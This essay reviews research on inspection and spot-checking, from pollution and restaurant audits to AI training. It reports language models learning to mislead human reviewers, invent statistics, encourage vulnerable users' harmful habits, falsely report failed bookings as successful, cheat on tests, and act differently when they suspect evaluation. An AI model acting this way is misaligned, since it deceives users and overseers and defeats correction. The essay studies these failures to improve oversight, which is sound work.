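An inspection can fail before it begins if the inspected party chooses the inspector. In Gujarat, industrial plants used to hire and pay the private auditors who reported on their pollution. According to *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher.

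The experiment included 473 plants, of which 233 entered a new system. In that system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the readings. The auditors' reports became more truthful, far fewer plants passed their audits on false figures, and the plants then reduced their emissions. 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of development programmes, reported that the regulator began changing its rules in response.

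This is probably the most encouraging result for random assignment of evaluators, but the new system changed several things at once. Random assignment stopped plants from choosing their auditors, central payment removed the auditors' reason to please the plants, and repeat readings made lying risky for the auditors. A regulator that chose each auditor itself instead of at random, paid centrally and repeated some of the readings might have done just as well, so the benefit may not have come from the plants' uncertainty about who would turn up.

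Random assignment also offers little protection once the inspected party knows the assignment and has time to act on it. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines a reform in China that assigned outside firms to run cities' air-quality stations. It found no relation between a city's characteristics and the firm it received. But cities then signed other contracts with their assigned firms, and measured pollution dropped noticeably around the time of signing. There was no such drop for contracts where the officials were 58 or older and so past the age for promotion.

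The Indonesian road project had a similar problem when ordinary villagers acted as inspectors. Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. The forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When the village government was involved, officials could steer the forms to their supporters.

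What the villagers checked also depended on who they were. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points but had no effect on missing materials, which were a much larger part of the cost. Olken's explanation is that workers came to the meetings to defend their own pay, while the benefit of a thicker layer of gravel was shared by everyone, so no one in particular had much reason to check it. Choosing reviewers at random from a group like this would not have led them to pay more attention to the gravel.

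### New inspectors and returning ones

Changing inspectors has two effects that are easy to confuse. A new inspector may notice things a returning inspector has stopped seeing. The change also removes the returning inspector's familiarity, which may include a cosy relationship with the owner or useful knowledge of where problems tend to be.

Restaurant inspections in Florida provide the best measurement of how a new inspector affects the number of violations reported. In the raw records, violations often jump when the inspector changes, partly because inspectors differ in strictness and priorities. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, adjusted for these differences and found that a new inspector still reported 13 to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attribute this mainly to greater attention the first time someone inspects a restaurant.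 In an earlier version of the study, which used records from 2003 to 2010, the gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often.

The two parts of the jump would affect spot-checks differently. Training on many reviewers averages out their differences in taste. Averaging cannot increase $s$, but greater attention does, because attentive reviewers catch a larger share of flaws, including flaws they would have missed on a tenth visit.

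Factory audits point the same way, but they also suggest that experience matters. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at almost 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when someone on the team had been to the factory before. A lower count on a return visit is ambiguous on its own, because the factory may have fixed what the first team found. The Florida comparison avoids much of this ambiguity because the count there rises again when the factory gets an inspector who hasn't been there before.

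But *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* also reports that teams found fewer violations when they had less experience or training, were all male, or were paid by the supplier. Rotation therefore helps if it replaces one skilled auditor with another, but a beginner's fresh attention may not make up for the lost skill. The same trade-off arises in the long dispute over forcing companies to change their financial auditors, because a new audit firm owes the client less but also knows less about its accounts. The evidence in that dispute is mixed.

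### From mayors to trained policies

The evidence about inspectors applies more directly to spot-checks of a model than the evidence about the people they inspect, because a person still does the inspecting. Human reviewers of a model's output can lose attention, lack the means to prove a suspicion, or look only for what matters to them. The mayors, plant managers and village heads, however, are replaced by a model, which responds to checks differently.

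At an audit risk of 5%, even a perfect auditor makes theft unprofitable on average only if the penalty for getting caught is more than twenty times what the theft brings in. Prison or the end of a political career may well be that severe, and smaller penalties will deter people who dislike risk. An AI policy has no career to lose and, under standard training, no aversion to risk, so the developer has to supply the whole deterrent as a numerical penalty.

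Mayors also have to guess the odds of an audit. In Minas Gerais, more than nine in ten could expect to serve a full term without one, so what they heard about audits on the radio mattered. A model that wrote 100,000 answers during training under the same 8.6% risk would have about 8,600 checked. Its rewards would already reflect the risk, so keeping the odds vague would add nothing. Brazil's irregular draws did keep the odds vague, but that may not have added much there either. When Avis and colleagues simulated giving every municipality news of its neighbours' audits, corruption hardly changed, because some mayors would raise their estimate of the risk and others would lower it.

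In Indonesia, announcing audits improved spending before most of the auditors had arrived. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only afterwards, so the threat alone was enough. An announcement does not have this effect on a policy, because training does not make a trick rarer until a check has caught it and lowered the policy's reward.

Repetition matters most once audits start to deter the behavior they check. An Indonesian official built one road and had to think in advance of something the auditors would overlook, such as hiring a cousin. A policy can try thousands of variations, many of them by accident, and training reinforces whichever ones the reviewers let through. The shift towards unchecked benefits that Olken observed is therefore likely to be more thorough in a policy, even without any intent to evade review.

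An AI developer can enforce penalties more consistently than a government can. Zamboni and Litschig describe an Indian scheme that recorded whether nurses were present at randomly selected clinics. Absence fell at first, but within eighteen months the scheme had stopped working because the administrators who ran it undermined it. In training, software can apply the penalty every time a reviewer reports a violation, with no official who might excuse it.

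A developer can also get the fresh eyes that rotation brings without losing what earlier reviewers learned, which is hard to do with restaurants. Each output can go to a reviewer who has not recently read that policy's work, along with a list of the tricks that earlier reviewers found. A long list may, however, narrow the reviewer's attention to the tricks already on it.

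## Do models learn to fool human evaluators?

Models do learn to fool human evaluators, at least under some conditions. Training against an automated stand-in for human judgment has produced answers that also fool people who played no part in the training. Researchers disagree about how often ordinary training does this, because the experiment that first raised the question had serious flaws. Human reviewers also have weaknesses that exist whether or not a model has been trained to exploit them, and these limit what a spot-check can catch.

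### Reviewers with a time limit

Most research on reward hacking has studied whether a policy can fool a reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether the resulting answers also fool people. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on two tasks. In the reading task, the model gets a story of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, then picks one and argues for it. In the programming task, it writes a Python solution, which counts as correct if it passes every official test (34 on average).

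The training rewards were computed automatically. For the reading task, one run used a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. Another used a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous answers from two models. For programming, there were too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues based the reward on a pilot study in which reviewers mostly wrote two or three simple tests per program. A program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise.

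Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, then judged the answers to the reading questions. They had three minutes for each question, with the story in front of them. Ten students of computing or electronics judged the programs, spending up to ten minutes on each, and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training.

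| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Wrong verdicts, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of these settings. The false positive rates cover only questions that both versions of the policy got wrong, so the trained policy's higher rates are not due to it failing on different questions.

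In the first column, the reviewers' error rate was above 50%, which is worse than chance. If about half of the policy's answers were right, reviewers rejected right answers more often than wrong ones, and penalties based on their verdicts would have trained the policy to give wrong answers. In programming, the share of wrong programs that reviewers recognized, $s$ in the break-even formula, fell from 70% to 52%. With the LeetCode rewards and a random check on 20% of passing programs, that drop would change the penalty needed to deter a hack from about −18 to about −25.

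The policy never trained on these reviewers, so whatever fooled them had carried over from the automatic rewards. This is some evidence against the theory that unpredictability protects an evaluator. The programming students made up their tests on the spot, and none of those tests had appeared in the policy's training. Yet some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests that a reviewer wrote, whereas wrong programs from before training typically failed the first. An individual reviewer's tests are hard to predict, but reviewers generally write simple tests, and a program that handles simple inputs will pass most of them. The crude two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with a reviewer's verdict, almost as high as the 0.63 between two reviewers.

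Reviewers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, which made reviewers rely more on testing. In the reading task, the trained policy's arguments for wrong answers were less often self-contradictory. The policy also got better at inventing evidence. One argument about open-access publishing used made-up economic statistics, and the reviewer gave them as a reason for agreeing.

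Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate, and their mistakes misled reviewers far less often, so the problem came from what the reward failed to measure. The researchers write that developers can usually tell a model has gone wrong by spot-checking a few examples, but a developer who does so can be misled in the same way as the study's reviewers.

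### The critique of 2026

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since heavily criticized the reading results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had meant to build on the study and began by rerunning its code. They first noticed that their trained policies each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting checkpoint that Wen's team had published already chose B 88.5% of the time.

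The code turned out to cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens before the policy saw it. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but no part of the story. Since the policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't identify it, training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

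They then corrected one of the three settings, which paired the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both the policy and the reward model the whole story, required the policy to reason before answering, and replaced Llama 2, which could not take in such long texts, with the newer Llama 3.1. Accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original setting, but now it rose from 49% to 72% during training, along with the reward, as the policy learned to earn reward by answering correctly.

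To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues put the truncation back and kept the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so by their definition the reward hacking was gone even with the truncation. This result is weaker than it may look, because Wen's central finding was that approval rose while correctness did not change. A policy whose reward climbs while its accuracy stays near chance may well be getting more persuasive, and they did not check this by showing its answers to people.

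In the programming experiment, the code truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens. A tight limit could favour dense code, which is harder to review. They did not rerun the experiment, but would be somewhat surprised if truncation explained most of its result.

The original team replied that they withheld the story intentionally, because real supervisors often lack the time to check a long source and the human judges in earlier debate experiments had not seen the whole story either. They added that truncation is common in popular training software, and that companies without a frontier laboratory's computing budget still have to accept it. Chandna and colleagues answer that the paper mentions neither choice, and that the judges in the debate experiments had other information for checking an argument. The critics are right on this point, because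 the paper presents its set-up as standard practice, and few developers would knowingly train a policy on questions it cannot answer.

The criticism leaves much of the original claim intact, though. The critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on users' reactions (the withdrawn GPT-4o update is a likely case). They doubt that the study shows much about how often it happens when developers train on paid annotators' judgments. They did not repeat the human part of the study or test the task-specific reward model, so their work does not overturn the finding that reviewers accepted far more wrong answers after the model was trained.

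The bug amounted to an accidental experiment on training with an evaluator that cannot check the facts, and a human spot-checker can easily end up in that position. Reading 5,000 tokens takes around a quarter of an hour, and Wen's reviewers had three minutes. The official answers had been set by people working in groups of three to five without a time limit. The reading task is therefore a reason to be wary of quick checks, but it provides little evidence against the slow, careful checks that the strongest version of the proposal has in mind.

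### Tuning a model for human voters

Chatbot Arena, run by LMArena, is the closest thing to a large public test of unpredictable human judgment. Anyone can type a prompt, read two anonymous answers and vote for one. Developers can't know who will vote, what they will ask or what they care about. The site turns the votes into ratings with a version of the Bradley–Terry model.

In April 2025 Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena's rankings. It took second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the article *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had released a different version to the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the experimental model gave longer and more heavily formatted answers. When LMArena tested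 the public version, it ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AI News.

In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena complained that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "customized" to optimize for human preference. The rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the entry did have "Experimental" in its name. Whether the entry was fair matters less here than that the tuning appears to have worked. It did not require knowing who was voting, because enough voters liked the same things.

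Whether it fooled them is harder to say. People may simply enjoy a chatty model, and nobody had an independent measure of which answers were better. A leaderboard can try to separate style from substance by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + \gamma z)}}$$

Here $z$ is the difference in a style feature, such as length, and $\gamma$ is the effect of that feature on votes, estimated from the votes themselves. If the feature is length, the ratings $r$ then compare answers as though they were equally long. This adjustment removes only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. It can also remove real differences in quality, since an answer is sometimes longer because it contains more.

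*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million Arena comparisons and identified 27 private variants that Meta tested on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. A provider that tests many variants and publishes only the best is doing best-of-n sampling with human voters as the evaluator.

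Picking the highest-rated variant partly rewards luck. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest measured rating would on average be about two standard errors above their true rating. Collecting new votes on the chosen variant would remove the effect of luck, but not an advantage that comes from tastes most voters share.

Singh and colleagues also measured how much a developer can gain from the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of test prompts resembling those on the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that gain may be real skill at the things people ask chatbots to do. Still, the model learned what visitors reward as a group, even though each visitor is unpredictable.

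El and Zou (2025) found, as Wen's study did, that a gain against a proxy carried over to people who had no role in the training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, they trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for an audience of 20 personas played by GPT-4o-mini. They then tested one of the trained models on real people, who chose its product pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

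El and Zou stress that dishonesty rose along with success, but it rose very little in the model that people judged. Misrepresentation went from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or from about 23 to about 27 of the 1,024 products. That can't explain much of a lead of about 12 points (56.2% to 43.8%). The larger increases, such as a near-tripling of disinformation in one model's social media posts, came from tests without human judges, and the other model's disinformation fell on the same task. The experiment is better evidence that persuasiveness transfers to people than that deception does.

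Arena voters and shoppers also differ from spot-check reviewers because they are untrained, may spend only a minute on a comparison, and are asked to say what they like. A paid reviewer with instructions and sources is more likely to look past the formatting, though that depends on how reliable such reviewers are.

### How much reviewers agree

The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the items rather than the raters. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) calculated it in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* for 1,600 machine-written summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers had rated each summary from 1 to 5.

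| | Among experts | Among crowd workers | All eight together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| Fluency | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Coherence | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Relevance | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

Experts agreed strongly on whether a summary matched its source, which a rater can check. They agreed no more than crowd workers did on relevance, which is closer to a matter of taste.

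If disagreement is only random noise, it does less harm than these figures might suggest. Under gentle optimization pressure, the initial gain in quality is proportional to the correlation between the score and true quality. That correlation is the square root of the score's reliability. A single crowd worker with a reliability of 0.49 would therefore produce 70% of the gain from a perfect judge with the same standard, and the average of four such workers would produce 89%.

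The last column shows why averaging is not enough. Each group agreed reasonably well within itself, but agreement fell sharply when Choi and colleagues pooled the groups. These figures imply a correlation close to zero between one crowd worker's score and one expert's. Averaging more crowd workers' scores would have given a more precise estimate of something almost unrelated to the experts' opinion. High agreement among reviewers can reflect shared bias as easily as accuracy.

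### Which errors people miss

A large experiment shows that how well people check supposed AI output depends heavily on the type of error. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 crowd workers each looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports and judged whether the figure shown above each table, "according to the AI", was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models make on this task.

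Workers caught 82% of mistyped numbers, such as those with two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though those rules were on the screen.

Under training pressure, these differences in detection would matter more than the average detection rate. The reflected penalty in the LeetCode experiments deters a hack only if reviewers catch more than half of its uses. If these workers checked every answer, the penalty would discourage typing errors, but conceptual errors would still raise the policy's expected reward. The policy would end up making mostly errors that its reviewers miss, and the reviewers would report that quality had improved.

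Workers who had earlier expressed scepticism about AI and automation caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, perhaps because it was small (75 pence) or because people were already doing their best. It also made no difference whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong, although Beck and colleagues had expected this to set the workers' trust for the rest of the task.

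One of their results applies to the design of spot-checks. Half of the workers had to supply the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and this group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. The effect was small, and by one measure overall accuracy did not suffer, since these workers also raised fewer false alarms. But training rewards a model for errors that reviewers miss, so the design of the review form matters. Many forms ask for a written reason only when the reviewer rejects something, which makes approval easier. Requiring a reason for approvals as well would make the effort more equal.

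Fatigue and stress could produce a similar bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) argues from the fact that a rater may judge differently in different states. If states vary at random, their effects average out like other noise. But if long shifts or distressing material push most raters the same way, they create a shared bias. Exhausted raters might, for example, come to prefer answers that offer quick emotional reassurance.

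This is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a test but present no data, and they acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from workers who moderate harmful content, not from those who rank chatbot answers. Even so, it is a reason to doubt that each new human judgment brings new errors, because reviewers who work the same shifts under the same quotas may be tired at the same time.

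Some reviewers may not judge the answers themselves. A reviewer paid per item can paste the answer into a chatbot and copy its verdict, in which case the developer pays human rates for an automated judge. If several reviewers use the same chatbot, they will make the same errors, and their agreement will look like a sign of quality. Assigning reviewers at random doesn't prevent this. Test items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong would be more useful.

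### Are people harder to fool than automated judges?

Automated judges are a weak standard of comparison for human evaluators. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) added persuasive phrases to flawed solutions without changing their content. Every language model judge in the study was vulnerable, and combining persuasion techniques strengthened the effect. The wording of a judge's instructions can matter just as much. In an experiment by Zhou that involved no training, several judges scored the same 1,920 programs, 16 for each problem. Changing one word to make the instructions lenient moved a Llama judge from −0.11 to +0.72 on a scale where positive numbers mean accepting too much and negative numbers mean rejecting too much.

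One word would probably not change a person's judgment as much, though this is a guess because these studies did not give people the same tests. However, the two-test reward in Wen's study was very crude, and training against it was still enough to mislead programmers who could run any test they liked.

Choi and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They took the fixed set of rated summaries, gradually gave more weight to those that a chosen evaluator scored highly, and measured how much the average rating from other people improved. Under light pressure, the gain follows the same form of curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n sampling. At a KL divergence of 0.1 from the original, evenly weighted set, the gain averaged 0.21 points on the five-point scale when the evaluator was a single human rater and 0.07 when it was GPT-4o.

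Choi and colleagues warn against comparing the two numbers, even though people appear to do clearly better, because the numbers refer to different human targets. The human evaluator also had an advantage, because quality was measured by other humans' judgments, and any taste they shared with the evaluator counted as quality. The optimization pressure was also far too low to bring out hacking. Even choosing the better-scoring of two answers usually produces a KL divergence of 0.19, almost twice the largest value in the comparison. The summaries already existed, so no policy was searching for new ways to score well with either evaluator.

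No published experiment appears to have trained one policy with human spot-checks and another with only a reward model, at equal cost and equal optimization pressure, and then compared their true quality. The usual obstacle is that people are expensive and too slow to score outputs during training. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* says that nearly all earlier studies of over-optimization used artificial evaluators for this reason, and its own "realistic" test used GPT-4o in place of human evaluators.

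However, sparse checks would not take a prohibitive amount of reviewer time. Suppose a training run produces 100,000 answers and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each one selected. Checking one in ten would take almost 1,700 hours. Checking one in a hundred would take 167 hours, slightly more than the 150 hours of human work in Wen's study.

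## Do models learn which evaluator they face?

Models can learn which evaluator they face if the prompt or conversation contains a clue, and they can then use a trick only on the evaluators who fall for it. Assigning reviewers at random doesn't help much in that case. The best evidence comes from simulated chatbot users, who reveal more about themselves than paid reviewers usually do. Recent models also reason about how they will be graded and often infer that they may be in a test. That undermines staged tests more than it does random checks of real outputs.

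### Two users in a hundred

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave the first clear demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot with ordinary safety training, and trained it further on the reactions of simulated users. In the central experiment, the chatbot acted as a therapist. A second language model played users who described problems such as gambling, smoking or violence, and it rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the replies counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. Training made replies like those with a thumbs up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs down less likely. The updated chatbot then answered more users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

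When every user gave high ratings to replies that encouraged the habit, the policy learned to encourage it within a few rounds. One simulated user was a pharmacist who was considering taking medicine from work and selling it to buy lottery tickets. The trained policy called the plan "clever" and explained how to keep anyone from noticing.

Many real users would not reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues next made only some users vulnerable. Each prompt included notes about the user, like the memory a chatbot keeps from earlier conversations. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the policy learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else proper advice.

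The notes may have revealed which kind of user the model faced, so Williams and colleagues tried other clues in experiments where half of the users were vulnerable.

| What distinguished vulnerable users | What the policy learned |
|---|---|
| Favourite colour in the notes (red or blue) | To target them, faster than with the original notes |
| Clear hints in the user's message, no notes | To target them, faster than with the original notes |
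| Faint hints in the user's message, no notes | Little after one message, but to target them after two |
| Nothing at the start of the conversation | To target them with many mistakes: harmful in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with others |

The colour result is the strongest evidence because a liking for red has nothing to do with gullibility, so the policy could only have learned the connection from the ratings. Williams and colleagues suspect that the original notes slowed learning because a safety-trained model is extra careful with someone described as gullible.

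Trick B, the flattery that works on one reviewer in ten, can show how strong a clue has to be. It gains 0.8 with the susceptible reviewer and loses 0.2 with anyone else, so it pays whenever the chance of facing a susceptible reviewer is above 20%. If a share $\pi$ of reviewers is susceptible, a clue raises the chance that far when it is more common with them than with the others by a factor of

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

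This threshold is 2.25 when one reviewer in ten is susceptible and 12.25 when one in fifty is, so rarer weaknesses require stronger clues. In the experiment without any clue at the start, the policy's harmful replies were 3.75 times as common with vulnerable users as with others. A clue of that strength would make Trick B worthwhile if one reviewer in ten were susceptible, but not if one in fifty were. A stored note that always matches the weakness is strong enough whatever the share of susceptible reviewers.

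### Tests and filters that missed the problem

Standard tests did not detect the targeting. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, and the policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model. This is probably because nothing in the tests marked a user as vulnerable, so they never triggered the behaviour.

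Reading real conversations at random would have been more likely to catch the misbehavior. If a policy misbehaves with 2% of its users, a random sample of 149 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one bad one. Even a long test may include none if it lacks the clue.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data to the training, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harm in the therapy conversations but improved scores on the standard tests, so the policy looked safer than it was.

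Filtering worked somewhat better. A separate model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it classified as harmful before they could count as good examples. Williams and colleagues tried several versions, including one that counted the removed conversations as thumbs down. The filters often reduced harm, but no version was best in every case. In the therapy conversations, the policy could still become consistently harmful by learning from borderline cases that the filter let through.

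In another setting, a booking assistant used a tool that always failed, and the user could not see the error message. Without the filter, the assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, and with it, the assistant learned to talk them out of booking, for instance by casting doubt on the trip. The second trick is harder for a judge to recognize, since a good assistant might also ask whether a trip is a good idea.

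The main limit of the study is that language models played all the users, and their instructions made the vulnerable ones reward bad advice. The experiments show that a model can learn to identify and exploit such users, but not how common they are or how real people would respond. Repeating the experiment with people in distress would be expensive and hard to justify. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not specific to one model.

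### What gives a reviewer away

Paid reviewers are harder for a model to identify than these users. Williams and colleagues point out that a policy normally has no information about the person who will judge its answer. The one exception they mention is reviewers who judge their own conversations with the model. Those reviewers' messages can reveal information about them, as the users' messages did.

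A spot-checker who reads finished outputs writes nothing that the policy can see, but the way a developer assigns the work may still reveal who the reviewer will be. If only one reviewer reads Portuguese, or the pharmacist gets every summary about drug doses, the prompt identifies the reviewer almost perfectly, even if the developer chooses at random which summaries to check. Matching reviewers to subjects is sensible, so the solution is probably to have several qualified people for each subject and choose among them at random.

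Removing facts that look revealing isn't enough, as the favourite colours show. A developer could instead train a small classifier to guess the reviewer from the prompt. If it does better than chance, the prompt contains a clue that the policy could use too. To test whether the policy uses it, the developer can change the clue and compare the answers. Williams and colleagues give two prompts that differ only in the notes on the user's character, and the same policy treated the two users very differently. A reviewer who read only one conversation would not have seen that the policy was tailoring its advice.

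### Reasoning about how the grading works

The policy in these experiments could learn whom to target from the ratings, without explicit reasoning about evaluators. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some of that reasoning is about the grading. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) calls this "metagaming", meaning reasoning about rewards or oversight that lie outside the task's scenario.

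Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. When OpenAI's o3 model was given these tests, the share of samples in which its reasoning referred to such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over part of its capabilities training, before any safety training. The training had included no alignment tests. Longer reasoning does not explain the trend, because this kind of reasoning, called metagaming, also rose on tasks where the length hardly changed.

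Some of the model's reasoning was about the kinds of checks that spot-check schemes rely on. In a software task that nobody could complete honestly, it considered whether "hidden tests" would expose its workaround. In a task about falsifying records, it speculated that a language model might score how believable its answer was, or that the grader might look for keywords. During the same training, it also became more likely to search its environment for the grader.

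Thinking about checks did not make the model behave well. In many of the alignment tests, its rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose while metagaming became more common. In the record-keeping task, later training cut metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for behaving well or had stopped writing down the bad ones. In the impossible software task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

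A model's behavior may depend more on what it expects the grader to want than on whether it expects to be graded. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models respond when they meet a warning or a restriction during a long task. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation had no significant effect. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation had a large effect, and the true purpose moved the success rate in the opposite direction from a false one.

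All six models also did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when tested. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the test's purpose. So a model's beliefs about the standard can distort a check even when the model isn't trying to cheat, and a check with a surprise standard may partly measure how well the model guesses that standard.

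A small experiment with a newer model gave a different result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task designed to offer a chance to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The line hints at the purpose of the test as well as its existence, so the result may not conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's.

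peralice calls the finding very tentative, and it rests on a couple of days' work and one honeypot. But Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring, which nobody had designed as a trap. Its good record on honeypots may therefore say little about its behaviour elsewhere.

If the finding holds up, announcing checks might work on some models as it did on Indonesian village officials, preventing hacks before a reviewer has caught any. But a policy might learn to behave well only on tasks that carry the announcement, so a developer who announces checks should include the notice on every task, even those no one will check.

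### Can a model tell a test from ordinary use?

Suspicion of tests is now common in both American and Chinese models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2, another Anthropic model, considered whether it was being evaluated. This figure comes from 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within months.

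A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for spot-checks only if it changes what the model does. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that it treated the situation as a test. A judge model concluded that this had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures don't give the direction or size of the effect. At least some models behave better when they suspect a test. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that covert harmful behaviour rose when experimenters removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

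One response is to make evaluations more realistic. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses Petri, an automated auditor that invents a scenario and acts it out with the model being evaluated. In the paper's scenarios, the model had to fix a program but could not make it pass one of its tests without cheating, and the auditor told the model not to change the tests.

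The realism test gave a judge model two transcripts, one from an audit and one from a real coding session, and the judge had to pick out the audit. The realism win rate is how often the judge picked wrongly, so 50% would mean it did no better than chance. Petri's usual audits scored 4.6%. When Petri could use real standing instructions, tools and code instead of invented ones, the rate rose to 32.8%.

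The more realistic audits did not significantly change how often the model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, cheated. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the crude audits had not understated cheating by much. But the judge still identified the audit in two out of three pairs, and Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is being audited. An older model, Sonnet 3.7, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, though the uncertainty was large. The main comparison also used only 25 real sessions, all from one researcher.

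Some tasks look like tests whatever their setting. In a scenario where the model learned it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, using real tools and instructions alone left the win rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario in more detail raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real conversations, it was more likely to mistake the ones with harmful requests for tests. Staged audits of rare and dangerous situations may therefore be the least convincing, although they cover the behaviour that developers most need to know about.

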